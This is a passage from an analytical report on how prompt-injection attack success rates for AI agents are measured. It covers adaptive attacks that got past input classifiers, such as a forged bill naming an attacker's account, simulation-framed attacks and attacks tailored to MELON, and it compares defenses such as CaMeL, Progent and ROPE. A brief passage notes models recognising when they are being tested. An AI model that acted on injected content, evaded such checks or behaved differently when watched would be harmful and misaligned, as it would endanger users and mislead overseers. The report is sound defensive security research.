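Ten attempts in one scenario are not independent samples of the situations an agent might meet, as the clustering of successes without safeguards shows. A bound of 0.23%, calculated from all 1,290 attempts, is therefore unjustified. Adding attempts to each scenario makes the test harder for the agent, but covering a wider range of situations requires more scenarios.

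Small differences near zero also mean little. With auto mode on, one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.8 in the same 129 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 3.6%. The difference between one success and none could easily be chance.

The 2.3% bound applies only to scenarios and attacks drawn from the same source as those in the test. It helps that Anthropic curated the 129 environments and kept them out of training, but the bound doesn't cover new techniques that the red-teamers didn't try, and a larger test with the same kinds of attack wouldn't change that. The rule of three measures only the uncertainty from a small sample, which may be a smaller problem than untested techniques.

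### Separating the defense from the model

Auto mode accounts for the zero that the headline attributes to Opus 5. Without safeguards, attackers broke Opus 5 in 11 scenarios with extended thinking on and 15 with it off. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 also scored zero with auto mode on.

A low ASR can also make a defense look good when the model would have ignored the attacks anyway. Comparing it with the ASR of the undefended model shows how much the defense contributed. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in two of Anthropic's tests, all with extended thinking on. In the coding test, the safeguard was a set of probes, which inspect tool results and flag what looks like an injected instruction, much as an input classifier does. Auto mode adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

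| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 0.93% | 0% |

Although the last column shows zero for both models, the result for Mythos 5 is good evidence that auto mode stops attacks, while the result for Sonnet 5 is much weaker evidence. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded almost a third of the time against Mythos 5 and less than 1% of the time against Sonnet 5.

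Auto mode has two layers, so its zeros don't show how well input classification works alone. The coding results show this at least roughly. The probes removed about 70% of successful attempts against three of the four models and hardly any against Mythos 5. Attackers broke 11 of the 40 coding scenarios against Mythos 5 with the probes on and 8 with them off, a difference presumably due to chance. In computer use, the probes cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%.

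These coding figures may also overstate how well the probes work. Gray Swan's automated attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran its attacks on the new ones. Training the attacker against the current model and its probes would be a harder test. However, Anthropic describes the overall threat model as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practice on the exact task they will meet or try 200 times unnoticed.

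Safeguards change over time, sometimes under the same general name. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attempts succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The low rate with the old safeguards was due almost entirely to the model, since those safeguards reduced it by only 0.4 percentage points. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives a rate of 0.5% with safeguards, while the card for Opus 5 gives 0.08%. Both give 31.5% without safeguards, so Anthropic had probably strengthened the safeguards in between.

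A baseline also helps when comparing tests of the same defense. The developers of Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls, reported that it cut the ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues ran it with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured a fall from 25.8% to 4.2%. Progent reduced the ASR by a factor of about 40 in the first test and about 6 in the second, so it did worse in the second despite the lower baseline. If the baseline is close to zero, like the 0.3% that Ma and colleagues report in *AutoDojo*, a defense has little left to reduce.

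A low attack success rate is sometimes partly due to another model. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 for prompt injection, it kept a product feature that lets a classifier block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8. This makes sense for estimating what users will experience, but the resulting rate describes the two models and the classifier combined.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. A buyer choosing an input classifier for another agent would learn little from these results, because a classifier bought separately does not come with Anthropic's model.

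### Rare attacks and false alarms

Every case in an ASR test contains an attack, so the ASR doesn't measure false alarms. Almost none of the documents an agent reads in normal use contain an attack, and false alarms on them can lead people to switch the classifier off.

Suppose one document in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier detects 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 documents, it will catch the one attack almost every time. It will also flag about 1,000 of the 99,999 benign documents. The chance that a flagged document is really an attack is

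(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Raising the detection rate to 100% would change almost nothing. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would bring the number of false alarms per attack caught down from about 1,000 to about 10.

A service that reads 10 million documents a day would have 100,000 false alarms at the original rate. Checking them at one minute each would take nearly 1,700 hours. A developer might raise the threshold to avoid this work, and an ASR measured at the original, lower threshold would no longer describe the system customers use.

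The same arithmetic shows why an ASR isn't the chance of a security breach, a point TechRepublic makes about OpenAI's figures. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attacks multiplied by the ASR. The service above would receive 100 malicious documents a day, so an ASR of 1% means about one success a day, and ten times as many attacks would mean about ten. The damage also depends on how much harm each success does, which expected loss takes into account.

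Attackers can change the base rate too. The one in 100,000 is an average over everyone's documents, and a company that has just become a target may receive dozens of malicious documents in a week. A defender can't predict that rate by counting attacks from a quieter period.

### What a failed attack is evidence for

In *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, pointed out that one successful attack proves a system is insecure, but no number of failed attacks proves it is secure, because the next one might work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly concedes that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings."

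Herley was mainly interested in a less obvious consequence. If nobody can show that a system is secure, nobody can refute the claim that a particular safeguard is necessary. Suppose a company runs an agent for years without an input classifier and has no incidents. Someone who thinks the classifier is essential can always reply that the company has been lucky or hasn't noticed the attacks. Security advice therefore tends to accumulate, since new attacks are a reason to add safeguards but no event is ever a decisive reason to drop one. This is awkward for the makers of classifiers as well as for their critics, because the claim that every agent needs a classifier is no easier to test than the claim that a given agent is secure.

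A narrower claim can be tested, for example that a certain team with a certain budget and level of access will fail to make the agent send money. A failed attack also provides some evidence about attackers in general, and how much depends on how likely the attack was to expose a weakness if there was one. Let *h* be the prior probability that the defense has an exploitable weakness, and *d* the chance that the testers would find it. If they find nothing, the probability falls to

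*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *h*]

Suppose *h*, the probability before testing that a weakness exists, is 90%. If a skilled red team with plenty of time would find the weakness 80% of the time (*d* = 80%), its failure to find one lowers the probability to 64%. If a static benchmark would reveal it only 10% of the time, a clean score lowers the probability to 89%. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real *d* for any of the tests above, but they show why an ASR of zero from strong attackers can be much stronger evidence of security than a zero from a fixed list of attacks.

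The undefended baseline gives some idea of *d*. In Anthropic's browser test, the red-teamers' attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards in 81 of 129 scenarios, so the team could hijack a capable agent. But getting past auto mode may require different attacks, and a team that is good at misleading a model may be worse at evading the classifiers around it. A better check would be to give the team a defense with a known flaw and see whether they find it.

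Failed attacks are weaker evidence if the agent behaves differently when it is being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being in a test than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behavior harder to predict. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Neither finding is about prompt injection, but a model that suspects a web page is part of a test may well be less likely to follow instructions on it.

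## What happens to near-zero rates when the attacker adapts

The most direct test of a near-zero success rate on static attacks is to attack the same defense adaptively. Several groups have done this since 2025, with attackers who differ widely in what they know and how many attempts they get. Some rates rose above 90%, and others rose by only a few percentage points.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight defenses and succeeded more than half the time against each. Their attack used gradients, which require a copy of the agent's model, so it doesn't work directly on models that companies keep on their own servers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* adds that the tests covered only single-turn interactions, which are simpler than most real agent tasks.

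### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses, testing ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one did, keeps the most promising, and uses them to write the next batch. They ran the loop in four ways:

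- Gradient methods calculate which changes to the text would make the model's desired response more likely. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable and used them on only one defense.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and revises the attack over five rounds. Training on many such sessions makes it a better attacker.
- In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts while a second model grades the results from 1 to 10. The search can query the agent up to 800 times for each test case.
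- Human attackers took part in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues tested the four input classifiers on AgentDojo against the automated search and human attackers. After each attempt, the search received the classifier's score and verdict. They gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defense, regardless of how much computing that took.

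With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search succeeded in at least 90% of cases against Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. It also succeeded in at least 95% of cases against two prompt-level defenses, one that marks untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request after it. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks, but the search succeeded 96% of the time.

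Attackers can do better when they know how a defense works, as the results for MELON show. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarize what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from planted text. Against Llama 3.3 70B, a search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, because some of its attacks happened to work only in the original run. After Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the MELON paper and code, it wrote attacks designed to work only in the original run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

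### How much the classifiers contributed

The classifiers differ widely in ways the headline figures don't show. For two of the four models tested, the table gives utility and the success rates of both AgentDojo's static attack and the search.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Search | Utility | GPT-5 Mini: static | Search | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
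| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% | 61% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, only PIGuard brought the static attack's success rate close to zero. Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor barely reduced it, so they offered little protection here even before the attacker adapted.

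GPT-5 Mini ignored the static attack even without a defense. Its 0% rates are therefore no evidence that the classifiers work. The search broke the undefended agent in 75% of cases. (The 81% for Protect AI doesn't mean that the classifier made things worse, because Nasr and colleagues left out some attack goals that it made impossible.)

PIGuard reduced the search's success rate by 29% to 39% on each of the four models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to 46. But the agent also completed only about half as many user tasks with PIGuard.

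A case counts as broken in these rates if any of up to 800 attempts works, so they are much closer to the repeated-attempt rates discussed earlier than to the chance that a single email succeeds.

The human attackers beat all 40 contest challenges without knowing whether a defense was in place. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans, since hundreds of people may have worked on a scenario that the search tried only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

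The contest's success rates per attempt are hard to interpret. In one scenario, 23.8% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with Prompt Guard 2 in place, compared with 9.3% without it. The contest rewarded short attacks, so people who had found one that worked may have kept submitting trimmed versions of it, which would raise the rate. That is more likely than the filter making the agent so much easier to attack.

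### An attacker who sees only successes

Ma and colleagues designed AutoDojo around the more modest attacker described earlier, who doesn't know the defense and sees only successes.

AutoDojo starts with a ranked list of existing attacks. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the list, reasons about why some attacks did better than others and what kind of defense might be active, and writes one new attack. AutoDojo plants the new attack in a document, runs the agent on several user requests that lead it to that document, and ranks the attack by how many times it succeeds. After six rounds, AutoDojo returns the best new attack.

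Scoring each text on several user requests makes the attacker's task harder but more realistic. Someone who plants an attack in a hotel review can't choose which agents will read it or what their users have asked for.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on five main models, using 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, PIGuard stopped every static attack, but AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. The success rate rose from 7.2% with static attacks to 15.4% with adaptive ones for Protect AI's classifier, and from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, a language model that removes injected instructions. Prompt Guard 2 had little effect on either kind of attack. The four defenses that constrain the agent's actions were more effective against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 9.0% of the time or less on every model.

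In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The static attack adds a note addressed to the assistant, and PIGuard deletes nearly all of it. AutoDojo's successful version reads like an ordinary bill but names the attacker's account. No sentence in it looks like a command, so PIGuard passes it unchanged and the agent pays.

### One classifier, many success rates

The 28.0% figure for PIGuard is the highest of the five that Ma and colleagues report. PIGuard's static ASR was 0% on every model in the table.

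| Agent's model | Adaptive ASR, no defense | Adaptive ASR, PIGuard | Utility, no defense | Utility, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 28.0% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 10.5% | 89.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.7% | 5.1% | 77.2% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 4.6% | 63.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 70.2% | 47.4% |

The five models had identical results against static attacks but quite different results against adaptive ones. The models' own resistance explains only part of this difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second most vulnerable model without a defense, but with PIGuard it had the second-lowest attack success rate. Perhaps attacks subtle enough to get past PIGuard were too subtle to influence Gemini.

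This difference between models depends on the tasks. On AgentDyn, which has more complex tasks, PIGuard's adaptive ASR was 14.8% with GPT-4o mini and 13.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o mini, attacks got past PIGuard and succeeded 56.3% of the time in banking, but only 15.2% in Slack and 8.6% in travel.

The attack success rate also depends on which adaptive attacker is used. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier automated methods the same budget. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, the best of them succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 28.0% for AutoDojo.

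Across the two studies, PIGuard's adaptive ASR ranges from 0.8% to 71%. Nasr and colleagues got higher figures partly because their search could tailor a text to one case and needed only one success, while AutoDojo's text had to work for several requests. The two teams also used different parts of AgentDojo, as Nasr and colleagues left out the banking tasks, where PIGuard did worst in the other study. Each figure describes a combination of classifier, model, task and attacker, so none should be treated as the true attack success rate against PIGuard.

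AutoDojo's rates are also probably lower than a real attacker could achieve. On an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, the static attack succeeded 50.4% of the time and AutoDojo's attacks only 34.7%. Ma and colleagues explain that they required AutoDojo to return a new text even when an existing one worked better; a real attacker would use the better one.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because Ma and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The 0.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 is three successes in 389 cases. The loss of utility is much clearer. PIGuard lowered the task completion rate by 23 to 44 percentage points, apparently because it removed sentences the agent needed.

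### Tasks that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much they leave to the content that the agent reads:

- A fully specified task states the action and every detail, such as changing the user's address to a given street and city.
- A task with open parameters states the action but leaves some details to the content, such as paying a bill whose amount and account number are in a file.
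- A task with an open action leaves even the choice of action to the content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address.

With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when tasks were fully specified, 31.1% when they left parameters open, and 54.2% when they left actions open. With Protect AI's classifier, the rates were 3.9%, 18.5% and 45.8%. This fits the earlier argument about ambiguous text. If the user has told the agent to do everything on a list, an attacker can add an ordinary-looking item, and a classifier that looks for commands has little to detect.

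The evidence for the size of the effect is weak. AgentDojo has only four tasks with open actions, which make up 24 cases, so 54.2% is 13 successes. Three of the four tasks are in the Slack setting and none are in travel, so the setting could explain some of the difference. With PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 4.7%, 3.8% and 12.5%, and the last is only three successes.

AgentDyn has twelve tasks with open actions. The expected order generally appeared in its coding and shopping settings but not in its daily-life setting. There, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o mini agent succeeded over 66% of the time for every type of task. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agent takes similar steps in the daily-life setting whatever the user asks, and so reads about the same number of injections.

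The result still matters because users usually delegate work to agents to avoid spelling out every detail. A test made up mostly of precise requests will therefore tend to understate the attack success rate they would face in practice.

### A public contest with 272,000 attempts

A much larger contest had lower success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer to the user.

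The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, but they include every failed attempt by every participant, experienced or not. The gap is smaller when measured by scenario. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest and Opus 4.5 in 13.

The results for Opus 4.5 are good evidence that training can make a model much harder to attack. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it, an average of over 300 per scenario, and none succeeded in 24 of the scenarios. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. That goes a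 little too far, since a more skilled attacker could do better.

The attacker's skill seems to matter a great deal. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the most widely successful family, which presented the situation to the model as a simulation. With small changes, these attacks worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models.

For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the contest. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly edited copy of a working attack counted as another success. The steady rise therefore doesn't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses.

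The contest gives no direct evidence about input classifiers, because the organizers asked companies to switch theirs off. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. In one later comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K2 followed 35% of a set of known attacks without reasoning and 30% with it.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker who can't practice on the target might practice on another model. To test this, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the contest's successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

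*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among agents that use websites. Six models were tested on the same 630 combinations of task and attack, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted link or button. The success rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

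Some of this asymmetry arises because far more attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1 than on GPT-5. Out of 630 attacks, about 271 worked on DeepSeek-R1 and about 82 on GPT-5. Of those 82, 88.8%, or about 73, also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but they make up only 27% of the attacks that worked on that model. Even if all 82 had worked on both models, only about 30% of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 would have worked on GPT-5.

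Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, compared with about 43% of all attacks in the set. The two rates would be about the same if the models had unrelated weaknesses, so the difference shows that they share weaknesses.

Participants in the contest could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have made transfer look easier. Neither study tested transfer between classifiers, and an attack that fools several models might still contain wording that a classifier recognizes.

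### Where automated attacks fall short

Hofer and colleagues tested automated attacks on agents with no added defense, using 80 AgentDojo cases. They compared a gradient method with a search in which one language model writes attacks and another grades them. With GPT-5 as the attacker, the search succeeded about 45% of the time against the small open model Qwen3-4B, but only 4.5% to 4.7% against GPT-5 itself.

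The gradient method did worse, even though it had full access to the model's weights. It succeeded about 24% of the time on Qwen3-4B, and choosing changes at random worked about as well as using the gradients. When attacks developed this way had worked on Qwen3-4B and were tested on other models, they succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who can practice only on a small open model is therefore at a real disadvantage.

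Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times. Although the average success rate against GPT-5 was low, the version of the search designed to produce attacks for many tasks at once broke the model at least once in 30% of cases. It never succeeded on the travel tasks, which they had kept out of the search.

The result also depends heavily on which model writes the attacks. When GPT-5 mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, the success rate of this version against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Attackers will get better models over time, although safety training may limit how much those models help. GPT-5 mini often refused to write attacks, and some attacking models produced text that warned the target about the injection.

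GPT-5 mostly ignored texts that claimed the authority to override the user's request. It also tended to stop and ask for more details, which defeats an attack that depends on the agent acting alone. The attacks that worked looked like normal document content or presented the harmful action as a step needed to finish the user's task.

Input classifiers could become less useful, because the crude attacks they catch best are the ones that newer models increasingly ignore anyway, while the remaining attacks look more like ordinary text. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues give this idea mixed support. With GPT-5 Mini, Prompt Guard 2 made no difference to the search's success rate, but PIGuard reduced it from 75% to 49%.

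### Six thousand emails and no leak

Some public tests have ended without a successful attack. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026) describes a challenge called hackmyclaw, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people sent roughly 6,000 emails, and none of them got the secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against revealing credentials, running code or sending data elsewhere because of something in an email.

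All 6,000 emails failed, which is evidence of resistance. If each had a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the public contest, about 30 would have worked. But participants in that contest also failed to break Opus 4.5 in 24 scenarios, so a single scenario that nobody breaks isn't very surprising. The emails tested one assistant with one secret, so they don't show how the same model would handle other tasks.

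The task was also relatively easy to defend. No email should ever make the assistant reveal its credentials, so a rule against revealing them can be absolute, whereas an agent that processes invoices can't have an absolute rule against payments. Willison thinks the result fits other signs that training has made these attacks much harder. He still wouldn't deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

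Anthropic commissioned a broader test of its coding agent, Claude Code, from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attempts covered 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% on the attack success rate in similar scenarios.

Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, that he said worked 80% of the time. It got the agent to run downloaded code that loaded a hidden malicious file. In a few runs, Claude detected the problem and issued a command to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked that command. Willison agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed planted instructions. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the commissioned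 test's result, but it could do a user the same harm.

### Strong attackers and old targets

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers the classifier's score after every attempt, which no email assistant reports to a stranger. Someone who sells or uses a classifier could reasonably object that such advantages are unrealistic, but attackers can compute the scores themselves for three of the four classifiers.

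Seeing the classifier's scores may not help an attacker much. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo's attacker PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker focused on getting past the classifier and wrote texts that no longer persuaded the agent. A better search might have balanced the two goals, but an attacker can do well without this information.

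The number of attempts is a more serious concern. Most of the searches by Nasr and colleagues stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and someone who sent that many malicious emails to one company would risk getting caught. AutoDojo needs fewer rounds. Its success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve, but each round runs the agent on several tasks. An attacker can practice this way on a product anyone can buy, but against a company's private agent they have to rely on attacks developed on other models or on a few blind attempts. The adaptive rates above therefore probably overstate the danger to private agents.

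The objection about old and small targets is also partly right. GPT-4o mini came out in 2024, and PIGuard's ASR was much lower on the other models. Ma and colleagues separately tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more capable model. PIGuard again stopped every static attack, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time, and utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. None of these adaptive tests paired PIGuard, Prompt Guard 2, Protect AI's classifier or Model Armor with a model as resistant as Opus 5, so they don't show how such a combination would perform.

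Newer models would probably lower the success rates, but that doesn't strengthen the case for classifiers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant of the five main models in Ma and colleagues' tests. With no defense, AutoDojo succeeded against it in about seven of 389 cases. Adding PIGuard reduced this to three, but the share of users' tasks the agent completed fell from 70.2% to 47.4%.

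## Defenses that do not need to recognise the attack

Action-constraining defenses use software outside the model to limit what an agent can do. Even if a forged payment request gets past every classifier, that software can refuse to send the money. People who call input classifiers an arms race often have this alternative in mind, and they usually cite SQL injection as the precedent.

### How databases stopped SQL injection

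Many websites look up data by inserting what a visitor types into a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A shop might find a customer's orders with a command that contains the customer's name between two quotation marks. In SQL injection, an attacker types a quotation mark followed by more SQL. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest as part of the command.

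Filtering the input worked badly against SQL injection. A filter that removes quotation marks breaks the name O'Brien, and attackers kept finding other ways to write the same code. Parameterized queries solved the problem for developers who use them. The developer sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses the command before it receives the name. The database then compares whatever the visitor typed with the stored names and never runs that text as code.

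Placeholders work because SQL has a grammar that lets the database tell code from data, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. Natural language has no such grammar, and language models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. A developer can mark an email as data, but the model still has to understand the email to summarize it, and nothing guarantees that it won't follow instructions it finds there. Any equivalent of the placeholder therefore has to be in the software around the model.

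Parameterized queries protect the structure of a command but don't check whether its values are true. They will insert a fraudster's account number just as they would a legitimate one, and defenses for agents have the same limitation.

### A planted payment in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, splits the agent's work between two models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values such as a date or a summary, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the call and the labels on its values, then allows or denies the call.

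In the earlier example, a user asks for a summary of new emails, one of which tells the agent to pay the sender $1,000. The planning model writes a program that fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarize them, and returns the result. The program contains no payment, and the email can't add one because the planning model never reads it. The planted text may still fool the quarantined model, but the user would only get a bad summary.

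*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity as the guarantee that what the agent reads can affect which branch of the program runs, but can't create a branch that the planning model didn't write.

The guarantee is not enough if the user asks the agent to pay a bill and an attacker has changed the account number on it. The program then includes a payment to whatever account the quarantined model finds on the bill, so the agent would pay the attacker while following its plan exactly.

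The labels can prevent this. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a rule that forbids transfers if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Under such a rule, CaMeL would block the payment or ask the user to confirm it, an option that *PolicySniff* (2026) describes. It would treat a legitimate bill the same way, because the bill's account number would carry the same label.

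### The same payment in Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools, without changing the agent. The checker enforces a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted.

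For the email summary, the policy would allow the agent to read messages and little else. Unlike in CaMeL, the model that chooses the actions reads the planted email and may follow its instructions. If it tries to make the payment, no rule allows the call, so Progent returns an error and the agent can still finish the summary.

The bill is harder because the user's request doesn't say whom to pay. After the agent reads the bill, a model can propose a new policy that allows a payment to the account it lists. Progent then compares the two policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, and let *P*′ be the proposed policy. If

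*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. A logic solver makes the comparison, so no wording on the bill can talk it into a different answer.

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning the agent's permissions can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion. In their AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. With the forged bill, though, the user would have to notice that the account number is wrong. And if the first policy had allowed payments to anyone, Progent wouldn't prompt the user for approval.

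### Where a value may come from

A more recent defense, described by Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, checks the origin of values but doesn't fix the agent's plan in advance. For each tool, the developer lists the arguments that could cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment. When a task begins, a model that reads only trusted input decides where each of these values may come from. There are three trusted origins:

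- the user's request and verified identity
- messages from an authenticated sender whom the user named
- the user's own records, such as a list of past payments

When the agent tries to make a payment, ordinary code checks whether the account number appears in full in an accepted source. If the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email, the code accepts an account number from a message sent from Alice's verified address and rejects one from a message that only claims to be from her. In the terms of contextual integrity, this check verifies the sender but not whether anyone approved the payment.

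In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, which contained no attack, ROPE refused to pay a genuine electricity bill. The user had said that the payment instructions were on the bill, and the supplier's account number appeared nowhere else. Anyone could have written the bill's text, so ROPE could not accept the real account number without also accepting a forged one.

### What the guarantees assume

ROPE comes with proofs of two guarantees that a classifier doesn't offer. Under its assumptions, a value found only in text that an attacker could write can't reach an argument covered by the origin check, and rewording untrusted text can't change whether ROPE accepts a given value. But the proofs, like those for CaMeL and Progent, depend on a correct policy, correct labels of origin, and a check on every action that matters.

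The policy is a weak point when a model writes it. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to adjust ROPE's default rules for each task, and static attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against an agent running GPT-4o mini. When Gemini 3 Flash adjusted the rules instead, the rate rose to 5.8%. Across 60 tasks, Opus loosened 2 rules and Gemini loosened 67. Forbidding any loosening brought the rate to zero with every model they tried, but with the cheaper models the agent then completed at most 18.3% of its tasks, compared with 36.7% in the original setup.

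Labels of origin can also be wrong when they are first assigned. These systems treat the user's request as trusted, so if someone tricks the user into pasting in an attacker's text, that text is labelled as trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues consider the assignment of these labels underspecified in every system they surveyed.

Trust labels can also get lost when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted a request in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but then put the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated its instructions as a trusted user's request and planned to send the email.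 The fix was to pass instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

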